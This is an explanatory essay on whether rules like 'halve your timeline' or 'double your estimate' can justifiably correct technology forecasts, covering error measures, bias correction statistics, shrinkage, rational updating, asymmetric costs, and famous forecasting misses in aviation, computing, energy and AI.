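# Can fixed directional corrections to technology forecasts ever be justified?

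## What a fixed directional correction is

A fixed directional correction is a rule that moves every forecast of some kind in the same direction by a set amount or factor, such as "halve your timeline" or "double your estimate". Technology forecasts, which put dates or probabilities on future inventions and their spread, are often wrong, and people who notice that the errors fall mostly on one side sometimes propose such a rule. Programmers and AI researchers share informal versions, and some governments add a set percentage to estimates for public works.

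A forecaster in 2026 might give a 50% chance that some machine will exist by 2040. This is the raw forecast, meaning the forecast as its source gave it. Its median, the date by which the machine is as likely as not to have arrived, is 14 years away. The rule "halve your timeline" moves the median to 2033, 7 years away. It also moves the other dates, so if the forecaster gave 10% by 2030 and 90% by 2076, the halved forecast has 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2051.

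The corrected date also moves as time passes, because the rule halves the wait from the day of the forecast. If in 2030 the forecaster still names 2040, the rule gives 2035. If in 2036 the forecast is still 2040, the rule gives 2038. Until the technology arrives, the corrected date becomes six months later with each year that the raw forecast stays the same.

### Four kinds of rule

Halving the wait is only one way to get from 2040 to 2033. People who call for a correction seldom specify which of these they have in mind:

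- a shift in years: subtract seven years from every date;
- a multiplication of the wait: halve it, or double it;
- a change in the assumed pace of progress: keep the forecaster's view of how much progress the event needs, and change how fast that progress comes;
- a change in probabilities: leave the dates alone and raise or lower the chance attached to each.

The table applies one rule of each of the first three kinds to a short, a middling and a long forecast. For the pace rule, a 14-year wait counts as 14 years' worth of progress at the 2026 rate, and the rate then grows by 20% a year. (A pace that doubles at once and stays there gives the same answers as halving the wait.)

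| Raw forecast | Subtract 7 years | Halve the wait | Pace grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 5 years ago | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 14 years away | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| 40 years away | 33 years | 20 years | 11.6 years |

The columns match at 14 years because they were constructed to, and they differ almost everywhere else. The shift gives a date of 2021 for a machine that does not exist yet. At 40 years, the shift makes little difference, while the pace rule cuts the wait by more than two thirds.

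A rule that corrects probabilities needs a full curve, giving the chance that the machine will have arrived by each year. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of it arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is a little under 5%. The chance that it will have arrived is then 9% by 2028, 50% by 2040 and 86% by 2066. Doubling the odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) raises these figures to 17%, 67% and 93%. Halving the wait raises them to 18%, 75% and 98%. The two rules give nearly the same result for 2028, but by 2066 doubling the odds leaves a 7% chance of no machine, while halving the wait leaves 2%.

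The assumed pace matters most where progress compounds. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The best model then stood at about five hours, and her median forecast was 24. Seven weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged that far too low and guessed over 100 hours. Her footnotes show how much the forecast depended on the assumed pace. A doubling every seven months or so, the trend since 2019, gives about 16 hours. The faster trend since 2024, a doubling every four months, gives 43, and the pace of 2025 alone gives 54. The choice of trend more than triples the forecast for one year ahead and would change a two-year forecast more than tenfold.

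A correction to the pace also depends on which raw forecast it starts from. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compares actual progress with the pace predicted in the group's own scenario of very fast AI progress. Measured progress on coding tasks ran at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the group's forecast and at 0.66 times the pace of another, which the group had graphed wrongly. If a forecast put an event 14 years away, correcting it by the first figure would barely change the date, while correcting it by the second would add about seven years.

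Sometimes only one input to a forecast needs correcting. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on two older models of AI timelines, by Cotra and by Tom Davidson. According to Alexander, both were close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the figure turned out to be 200%. Replacing that number is different from halving the model's predicted timeline. A surprise can also call for two changes at once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) concludes that AI was further along than expected, which shifts the forecast, and that progress would be faster from there because more useful AI speeds up AI research.

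### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

The waiting-time ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, both counted from the day of the forecast. If the 2040 machine arrives in 2033 the ratio is 0.5, and the forecast was too late. If it arrives in 2054 the ratio is 2, and the forecast was too early. ("Optimistic" and "too slow" are best avoided here, since readers take them both ways.)

The arithmetic mean is a poor way to average ratios. A reader's comment on *Completion estimates*, a LessWrong post about project delays, illustrates this with two tasks, one that took twice as long as predicted and one that took half as long. These errors should cancel, but the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which would lead a planner to add a quarter to every estimate. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, which implies no correction.

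Taking logarithms has the same effect. The log error is the natural logarithm of the waiting-time ratio, so "twice as long" scores +0.69 and "half as long" scores −0.69. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists this symmetry and the lack of units as the measure's useful properties, though it divides the prediction by the outcome, so its signs are reversed. The log ratio is undefined when either number is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a log ratio to compare predicted with actual completions of study programmes, and adds one to both numbers because the actual count was zero in 209 of 608 cases. A waiting-time ratio would have the same problem if the event arrived on the day of the forecast.

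Some forecasters have long thought in ratios. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the mathematician I.J. Good, who in 1959 estimated the wait for a useful artificial brain at "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, which is asymmetric around 20 in years but symmetric in log error.

Bias is the average error of a set of forecasts, and scatter is how widely the errors spread around that average. Suppose four forecasts each gave ten years. In one field the events took 4, 5, 5 and 6.25 years, and in another they took 1.25, 2.5, 10 and 20. The geometric mean of the ratios of actual to forecast time is 0.5 in both fields, so correcting the bias means halving each forecast. In the first field, halving puts every forecast within 25% of the actual time. In the second, it improves two forecasts and makes the other two worse, including one that was exactly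 right.

Shifting a forecast's dates does not correct every kind of systematic error. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that AI models make systematic errors when predicting scientific advances, including overconfidence and what it calls "temporal conservatism". A fixed shift might correct a consistent bias in timing, but it would not correct overconfidence, which requires a wider forecast range.

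A forecast is censored if its event has not happened yet, so that only a minimum for the actual wait is known. If someone in 2016 gave five years for a product that still does not exist in 2026, the ratio of actual to forecast wait is at least 2. Dropping such cases badly distorts the record. For example, if a set of forecasts made in 2016 all gave 20 years, an audit in 2026 that dropped the censored ones would score only events that happened within ten years. Every scored forecast would be too late, with a ratio of 0.5 or less, however good the forecasters were.

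Probability forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Doubling the odds raises the forecast to 67%, which scores 0.11 if the event happens and 0.44 if it doesn't. This correction improves the average score only if events forecast at 50% happen more than 58% of the time.

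### The folk rules

Douglas Hofstadter published the best known of these sayings in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter's law is that things always take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. His example was computer chess. In the early days people expected a machine to be world champion in ten years, and ten years later the goal still seemed more than ten years off. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 18 years after the book was published. The law gives the direction of the error but not its size. Taken literally, it can't serve as a correction, because any allowance you make will be too small.

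"Double your estimate" specifies the size of the correction. A humorous list in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 collection that Good edited, credits the physicist Douglas Hartree with observing that a task takes twice as long as one might reasonably expect. Westheimer's Rule, as quoted in Suppin's *A Practical Vision for Software Management* (2003), is to multiply by two and move up to the next unit of time, so that a one-hour task gets two days. The factor therefore depends on the unit of the original estimate. An estimate in days grows by a factor of 14 and one in months by a factor of 24, while the 2040 machine would be 28 decades away.

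People mix these sayings up. A column in Communications of the ACM gives Hofstadter's law as projects taking "twice as long as planned", but Hofstadter's wording does not include the factor of two. The column is about how numbers make a rule of thumb look firmer than it is, and its test case is the rule that 80% of output comes from 20% of producers. In one of its data sets, the top 54% of producers were needed to reach 80% of output, and in another the top 4% were enough.

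*Completion estimates* tested doubling on one case, the delays of NASA's SLS rocket, which began in 2010, aimed for early 2017 and flew in 2022. Doubling the days remaining until the official launch date did better than a more sophisticated rule that adjusted the weight given to NASA's dates after each delay. At its worst, doubling predicted a launch a year too late in 2014 and more than two years too early in 2017, but over the last two and a half years its predictions stayed within six months of the actual date. *Completion estimates* acknowledges a risk of overfitting, which means tuning a rule to accidents of the cases it came from. Doubling fits this rocket because the launch took close to twice as long as first planned.

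Amara's law is a different sort of rule. Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, said in 1978 that we tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) also quotes J.C.R. Licklider's *Libraries of the Future* (1965), which had already called it a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Bill Gates's version, which WIST (2023) traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, uses two years and ten years instead.

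Amara's law is about the effects of technology, which are hard to score. Applied to dates, it implies that near-term forecasts are too early and long-term forecasts are too late, so the correction must change direction at some forecast length. Amara didn't specify that length. Licklider's version puts it between one and five years, and Gates's between two and ten, so neither shows which way to correct a four-year forecast.

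Who made a forecast may matter as much as its time horizon. *Futurism's Track Record* reports its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that educated opinion in any period badly underrates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but set their dates too early. The author asks for a systematic survey.

### The argument from repeated surprise

Some AI forecasters have argued for shortening timelines because progress keeps turning out faster than they expected. Their argument rests largely on a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up in 2021, in which paid forecasters predicted AI test scores a year ahead. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%. Scores on two other tests also beat the forecasts. On the fourth, which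 measured resistance to deliberately misleading images, progress was somewhat slower than forecast.

A reader of Eli Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) concluded that human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected, because all the forecasts had missed in the "things happened faster than we expected" direction. The reasoning is that short-range and long-range forecasts rest on the same beliefs about how fast the field moves. If those beliefs keep producing one-year forecasts that are too slow, the thirty-year forecasts are probably too slow as well.

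Lifland, who had taken part in the contest and whose own forecasts were far off, replied that a few data points should not change anyone's forecasts very much. An earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had found weak evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. He still moved his median for transformative AI from roughly 2060 to about 2050, partly because of MATH, and his median for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He described the method as an intuitive adjustment for "surprisingness" and called it brittle. The Olympiad adjustment was still too small, since AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

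That case favours the argument, but others from the same few years do not. If a forecaster has already adjusted for a surprise, a fixed correction adjusts for it again. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Steinhardt's new forecast for MATH was slightly too high, so an upward correction would have made it worse. Cotra's forecasts for 2025, which she scored in an earlier Planned Obsolescence post, were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on AI companies' revenue ($17 billion against a reported $30.5 billion, though she suspects the baseline she was given was wrong). Correcting all her AI forecasts in the same direction would not have fixed both errors.

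Forecasters' own revisions also change direction. FutureSearch (2026) tracked three of the AI 2027 scenario's authors, whose median dates for a superhuman AI programmer all moved later during 2025. In early 2026, two of the three moved their dates earlier. A correction based on the latest revisions would have changed direction within months.

The folk rules give very different dates for the machine forecast for 2040. Doubling the wait gives 2054. Halving it, in the spirit of the AI forecasters, gives 2033. Gates's version of Amara's law also implies a date earlier than 2040, and Hofstadter's law a later one, but neither specifies by how much. Choosing among these rules requires evidence that forecasts of this kind have a bias of about the same size across periods and sources, and that correcting for it reduces the error on new cases not used to choose the rule.

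## When correcting for past bias reduces error

Subtracting a source's average past error from its next forecast can improve the forecast, but it can also make it worse, because the average comes from a limited number of cases and the next case may not resemble them.

### Splitting the error

Statisticians often measure the error of a set of forecasts by the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. It splits exactly into two parts:

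mean squared error = bias² + scatter²

In both of the four-forecast fields described earlier, the bias in log error is −0.69, so bias² is 0.48. In the field with closely grouped outcomes, scatter² is 0.02, and bias accounts for 95% of the mean squared error. In the field with widely spread outcomes, scatter² is 1.20, and bias accounts for 29%. Halving every forecast removes the bias but leaves the scatter unchanged.

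Forecasts can also be right on average and still wrong in a regular way. To allow for this, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, extended a decomposition by the econometrician Henri Theil. They fitted a straight line to past results:

outcome = α + β × forecast

If α is 0 and β is 1, no straight-line adjustment would have improved the forecasts. Economists still use the Mincer-Zarnowitz test to check whether the fitted α and β differ from those values by more than chance would explain. The mean squared error has three parts: one from the bias, one from a slope other than 1, and a residual. Theil's "optimal linear correction" replaces each forecast with α + β × forecast, which removes the first two parts and leaves the residual.

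For waiting times, the line relates the logarithm of the actual wait to the logarithm of the forecast wait. "Halve your timeline" is the right correction if β is 1 and α is −0.69. If β is instead 0.5 and ten-year forecasts are right on average, events forecast for 2.5 years away take five years and events forecast for 40 years away take 20, which is the pattern Amara's law implies. In a record with equal numbers of 2.5-, 10- and 40-year forecasts, the average log error is zero, so checking only for bias would reveal nothing to correct. Halving the forecasts would make the short ones even worse.

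The share of error due to bias can differ a lot even within one group of forecasters. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined business forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion against an actual average of $296.4 billion, and bias made up 76% of the mean squared error. For the same group's forecasts of industrial production, bias made up under 2% and the residual 95%. Adding a constant would have reduced the error in the spending forecasts but done almost nothing for the production forecasts. In most of the sets of forecasts they examined, the residual was the largest part of the error.

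A biased source can be more accurate than an unbiased one. For example, a source whose log errors have a constant bias of 0.3 and a scatter of 0.5 has a mean squared log error of 0.34, while an unbiased source with a scatter of 1 has a mean squared log error of 1.

### How many past cases a correction needs

Write b for a source's true bias in log error, σ for its scatter, and n for the number of independent past cases. If you leave the next forecast alone, its expected squared error is b² + σ². To correct it you would like to subtract b, but you don't know b. You have only the average of the n past errors, which differs from b by a random amount with variance σ²/n. Subtracting that average removes b² and adds σ²/n:

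- raw forecast: b² + σ²
- corrected forecast: σ² + σ²/n

The correction therefore reduces expected error only if b² is greater than σ²/n, or in other words if n is greater than σ²/b².

Suppose events typically take half the forecast time, so b is −0.69, and σ is 1. (A scatter of 1 means that about two thirds of events fall within a factor of 2.7 of the typical result, in either direction.) Then n must be above 1/0.48, or about 2.1, so three past cases are enough for the correction to reduce expected squared error, but only from 1.48 to 1.33. Ten cases reduce it to 1.10, and no number of cases can bring it below 1.

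Smaller biases need far more evidence. The table gives the smallest number of independent cases at which a correction does better than no correction.

| Typical actual wait, as a share of the forecast wait | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 67% | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 80% | 6 | 21 | 46 |
| 90% | 23 | 91 | 203 |

These figures assume a record without censored forecasts.

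Estimating the slope as well as the average takes more cases. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, shows that the minimum for normally distributed data is the residual part of the error divided by the sum of the other two parts, rounded up, plus three. For the halving example, this gives six cases instead of three. Blanc treats the result as a rough guide and recommends substantially more cases, since real data have more outliers than the formula assumes.

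Earlier studies Blanc reviews had mixed results. Theil's correction reduced squared error by nearly 25% for one expert's forecasts of an economic indicator and significantly improved a set of 6,302 analysts' forecasts of company earnings. But it substantially increased errors on new data for all four economic series tested from a survey of 50 to 60 forecasters. One likely reason is that averaging so many forecasts had already removed much of the bias.

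### When the bias changes

So far, the new forecast has been assumed to have the same bias as the old ones. Mincer and Zarnowitz say that raising forecasts by the average past error helps in future only if the process being forecast and the forecaster's method stay basically the same. Blanc notes that a change of staff can be enough to break this condition.

Subtracting a perfectly known past bias improves on the raw forecast only if the new bias has the same sign and is more than half as large as the old one. For example, if halving forecast times was exactly right in the past, it still helps as long as events now take less than 71% of the forecast time. If they take 80%, an event forecast to take ten years happens after eight. The raw forecast is then two years too late, while the halved forecast is three years too early.

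Correcting economic forecasts for past bias can reduce error or increase it. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) tested corrections for average past error on decades of American survey forecasts made three quarters ahead. At each date, they used only the errors that forecasters could have known by then. The correction made the forecasts worse for 11 of 12 macroeconomic variables. It raised squared error by about 42% for the GDP deflator, a measure of inflation.

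Interest rates were the exception. The same correction improved the forecasts of all eight rates Eva and Winkler tested, and it cut squared error for the ten-year Treasury yield by about 30%. They link this to the long decline in interest rates, which forecasters underestimated for decades. Because the errors had one lasting cause, a correction based on early errors still worked in later years. It would have stopped working if forecasters had caught up with the decline or if rates had begun a long rise.

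### Many forecasts from one era

Forecast errors that share a cause are correlated, so a large record of them can contain very little independent evidence. If forecasters in the 1960s all failed to foresee the same invention, their errors are largely repeated observations of one surprise.

Suppose each log error is the sum of a lasting bias, a surprise shared by every forecast of the era, and a part peculiar to that forecast. If the last two parts vary equally, the errors of any two forecasts from the era have a correlation of 0.5. With correlation ρ, n forecasts are worth this many independent ones:

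n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 30 forecasts count as 30/15.5, or about 1.9, independent cases. Halving needed more than 2.1, so these 30 are not enough. If you use them to correct a forecast from a new era, with its own surprise, the expected squared error rises slightly, from 1.48 to 1.52. Collecting more forecasts from the old era won't fix this, because as n grows the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 and still below 2.1.

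The answer is different if the new forecast was made in the same years and with the same information as the old ones, but its event hasn't happened yet. The shared surprise affects this forecast too, and the average of the 30 known errors already includes it. Subtracting that average therefore removes both the lasting bias and the surprise, which reduces the expected squared error from 1.48 to 0.52. Even if the source had no lasting bias, the error would fall from 1 to 0.52.

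An era in this sense ends when the forecaster learns of the surprise and adjusts, as Steinhardt did after the first MATH result. So the misses of 2022 to 2025 may be a good reason to correct someone's 2021 forecast for 2030, but they are a much weaker reason to correct the forecast the same person makes in 2026.

### Shrinking the correction

The break-even condition depends on the true bias, and a short record can give a very misleading estimate of it. With a scatter of 1 and three past cases, an unbiased source has a 23% chance of showing a typical waiting-time ratio below 0.5 or above 2. A forecaster who halves or doubles forecast waiting times based on such a record is often correcting for chance.

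The remedy is shrinkage: apply only part of the estimated correction, and a smaller part when the evidence is thin. The right fraction depends on how large biases usually are. Suppose that true biases vary from field to field around zero, with standard deviation τ, and that you multiply the estimated bias by a weight w between 0 and 1. The average squared error you add to the unavoidable σ² is then

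(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²/n

The first term is the bias you leave uncorrected, and the second is the noise you bring in with the estimate. Their sum is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Let τ be 0.5, so in about two thirds of fields events typically take between 0.61 and 1.65 times the forecast wait. Suppose also that σ is 1 and that eight independent past cases give an estimated factor of 0.5. The weight on that estimate is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125), or two thirds. The natural log of 0.5 is −0.69, and two thirds of that is −0.46, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.63. The machine forecast made in 2026 for 2040 therefore moves to late 2034, while the full correction would move it to 2033. On average across fields, making no correction adds 0.25 to the squared error, the full correction adds 0.125, and the shrunken correction adds 0.083.

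With two past cases, the same estimated factor of 0.5 would move to 0.79, and with 30 independent cases it would move to 0.54. But 30 cases from one era with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.9 independent cases, so the factor for a forecast from a new era would be 0.80.

Shrinkage removes the sharp break-even point, since even a single case justifies a small correction, but it requires a believable value for τ. If τ were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the eight cases above would give a factor of 0.79 instead of 0.63. The value has to come from the records of many fields. Famous misses are a poor source because people remember them for being large. The formula also shrinks towards zero, which assumes that the average field has no bias. If forecasts in most fields ran too early, shrinking towards the average bias would be better.

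### Can you expect your own forecast to move?

A different kind of objection is that a rational forecaster could never need a fixed correction. If you expect that next year you will forecast an earlier date, you already have a reason to move your date earlier now. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the principle that your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each is.

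The principle allows the direction of a change in confidence to be very predictable. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Trump won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. There is a 99% chance that this person's confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

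Forecast dates behave in a similar way. For the forecaster who gives the machine a little under a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the expected wait is about 20 years. Each year, there is about a 95% chance that the machine doesn't arrive and the expected date moves one year later. If it does arrive, the date moves almost 20 years earlier. Weighted by their probabilities, these shifts balance exactly. An observer who looked only at the years before the machine arrived would see the forecaster move the date later every time, and might wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too early.

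A forecaster should still give at most a 50% chance to their probability later doubling, and at most 10% to its rising tenfold. Carlsmith found that he had made a related mistake. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant AI systems existing by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built. He realised that he would be more worried than that when he actually faced them, and concluded that 5% was too low. Once he had corrected the estimate, he had no reason to keep a standing rule for raising it.

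In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the principle into a test that works without knowing what evidence people saw. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is greatest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

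Their example is the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance goes to 50% and then to either 0 or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance goes to 0, and the movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should. When they applied the test to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% too much movement.

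That result doesn't support a fixed directional correction, because people who change their minds too much may do so in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one answer. They also prove that a series of expected values, however volatile, can't show irrationality unless you also know how uncertain the forecaster was. Published dates that keep moving earlier are therefore weak evidence of irrationality if they come without a range.

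Conservation of expected evidence limits what forecasters expect of their own errors, so years of misses on one side don't prove that a forecaster violated it. Farmer and colleagues, whom Eva and Winkler cite, find that rational people who start with firm views about a slow-moving trend can make errors that look predictable afterwards, because the evidence takes so long to overcome those views.

### Which forecast the rule applies to

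The objection is strong against a rule that people apply to their own best estimate. Suppose you estimate 14 years and your rule is to halve your estimate. Your new estimate is 7 years, so you must halve that too. After ten halvings, the estimate is five days. The only estimate that halving leaves unchanged is zero. Doubling has the same problem in the other direction.

A correction rule doesn't have to be reapplied to its own output if it applies only to the raw forecasts of a named source. "Take the median date in this group's annual survey and halve the wait" has a fixed starting point, and applying it once gives your own forecast. Similarly, someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high subtracts two kilos from the reading once. Conservation of expected evidence requires your own beliefs to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't require you to trust the survey group, which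 may lack evidence that you have, including its own record of errors.

You can even be the named source if the raw forecast is clearly defined, for example as the first number you write down before thinking about your past record. That number is hard to keep raw, because if you know it will be halved, you may write down a larger one, or you may already have allowed for past errors. A survey group may also study its record and change its method. In either case the old factor no longer matches the error, which may already be partly corrected, so a rule needs to specify the version of the source as well as its name.

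### When errors on one side cost more

A forecaster may have good reason to give a date that is too early or too late. Suppose you must choose a year in which to be ready for a new machine, and each year of being unprepared after it arrives is three times as bad as each year of being ready before it arrives. The best date is the one by which the machine has a 25% chance of having arrived. With a later date, the harm from more time unprepared would, on average, outweigh the benefit of less time waiting.

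If your median wait for the machine is 14 years, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural log of the wait, you think there is a 25% chance that it arrives within 7.1 years. You would prepare for 2033, the same date that halving the wait gives, but you would still think there is a 50% chance of the machine by 2040. Someone who halves the forecast as a belief thinks there is a 50% chance by 2033, and should accept bets that you should refuse. Preparing for early arrival is a decision rule, and it can be sensible even if the forecasts are unbiased.

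The right allowance also depends on how much you know. With the same costs and a scatter of 0.3, the 25% point is 11.4 years away, a factor of 0.82 instead of 0.51. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows more generally that the best bias varies over time with the uncertainty. A planner who halves every forecast as a precaution will prepare far too early for events whose timing is fairly certain.

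Much of the bias in real forecasts may arise because forecasters consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 professional forecasters of American output growth, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. The usual test, which treats errors in both directions as equally bad, rejected rationality for 29 forecasters at the 5% level. When the test allowed one direction to be worse, it rejected rationality for about as many as chance would produce. Many forecasters' records were consistent with rationality even if predicting too much growth was only one and a half times as bad as predicting too little. Elliott and colleagues caution that with such short records their test could easily miss real irrationality.

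A reader who weighs errors differently can still gain by correcting a forecaster of this kind, since the bias suits the forecaster's purposes and not the reader's. Correction can also help when a source reports a different point on its probability curve from the one the reader assumes. Surveys often don't specify whether respondents should give the average, the median or the single most likely value. For a skewed forecast with a median of 14 years and a scatter of 1, the single most likely date is only about five years away. If a reader treated a series of such dates as medians, events would typically take 2.7 times as long as forecast, even if every forecaster's full curve was right.

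Before correcting a published date, it helps to know what its source meant by it. If an agency has already moved the 2040 date to 2033 as a precaution, a planner who mistakes 2033 for the median and makes the same adjustment again will prepare for 2029 or 2030. Based on the agency's own beliefs, the machine has only about a 9% chance of arriving by then.

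## Famous misses in aviation, computing, energy and AI

People who want to correct technology forecasts toward shorter timelines often cite the Wright brothers or the splitting of the atom, while those who want longer timelines often cite fusion power. The table scores four well-known forecasts that were too long and four that were too short by waiting-time ratio.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast wait | Event | Waiting-time ratio |
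|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright: powered flight | 1901 | 50 years | 1903 | 0.04 |
| New York Times: a working flying machine | October 1903 | 1 to 10 million years | December 1903 | 0.0000002 or less |
| Ernest Rutherford: power from the atom | 1933 | none given | chain reaction, 1942 | none |
| Rémi Coulom: a computer beats top Go players | 2014 | 10 years | 2016 | 0.2 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | 1997 | 4.0 |
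| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 10 years | 1996 | 3.9 |
| Homi Bhabha: fusion power | 1955 | 20 years | not by 2026 | at least 3.6 |
| Airline industry: 1,250 supersonic airliners | 1967 | 11 years | not by 2026 | at least 5.4 |

Treating each forecast as a single date probably makes several of these misses look smaller than they were. Wright gave a minimum, so his median was presumably more than 50 years. Simon, Newell and Bhabha said "within", so their medians were presumably shorter than the 10 and 20 years they stated.

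### Too late: flight, the atom and Go

The evidence for Wright's remark is his own memory of it. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, which *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces, he confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. He was extrapolating from a poor season of glider trials. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and found that the gliders had performed poorly because the published figures they had used to design the wings were unreliable.

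The New York Times's million-year figure comes from an editorial mocking the Wrights' rival Samuel Langley, whose machine had just fallen into the Potomac. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. The figure was sarcastic, but people still quote it as a forecast.

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is the hardest of the four to score because it gives no date by which atomic power would or wouldn't be possible. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the report in The Times of 12 September 1933, in which he said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". A cable printed in New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), has different wording but also gives no date.

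The Times report also shows that Rutherford was discussing a particular process, firing protons at atoms. He was right that this uses more energy on average than it releases. Atomic power came from a different process, the neutron chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Leo Szilard thought of it on the day he read the report, and it first worked on 2 December 1942. If Rutherford did mean that atomic power would never come, no multiplier can correct his forecast, because "never" gives no number of years to multiply.

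Rutherford's public dismissal of atomic energy may not have been his real forecast. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon.

Coulom's forecast was at least a sincere guess. After a match in March 2014, a Wired reporter asked Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, when a machine would win without a handicap. He said "maybe ten years", but added that he didn't like making predictions. infoproc (2014) quotes the exchange and the article's description of Lee Sedol as perhaps the greatest living player. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo combined the kind of search that Coulom had pioneered with neural networks, which Go programmers had barely used in 2014.

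Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given much the same answer in 2007, and his ratio is about 0.85. An estimate of ten years was therefore nearly right in 2007 but five times too long in 2014.

### Too early: chess, fusion and supersonic airliners

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes all four predictions in full.

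The chess prediction is the best known, probably because it was the easiest to check. Simon and Newell had written a program that used rules of thumb to find proofs in logic, and they expected similar methods to work elsewhere. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 40 years later, it relied heavily on special chips that let it examine about 200 million positions a second.

The theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But people had posed the problem, so a judge who required the computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it would choose a later date and get a higher ratio.

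In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. That is a fair view if the test is whether something happens, but a planner also needs to know when it will happen.

For fusion, the score depends on the wording of the forecast. The Indian physicist Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in August 1955. According to a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008), he predicted that within two decades someone would find a method of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported the prediction as useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. No power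 station runs on fusion in 2026, so the ratio for Time's version is at least 3.6.

According to another IAEA account, the forecast came true "in some sense", because within 20 years physicists had confined hot plasma in magnetic vessels and detected neutrons from it. That would give a ratio of 1 or less. A third possible date is December 2022, when a laser experiment in California released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. That date gives a ratio of 3.4.

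More cautious physicists were too early as well. At the next conference, in 1958, the British physicist John Cockcroft endorsed a colleague's estimate that it might take ten years for fusion to produce as much energy as it used. It took 64 years, even if we count the 2022 experiment, which means ignoring the far larger amount of electricity that powered the lasers. That is 6.4 times as long as the estimate he endorsed, a larger miss in relative terms than Bhabha's.

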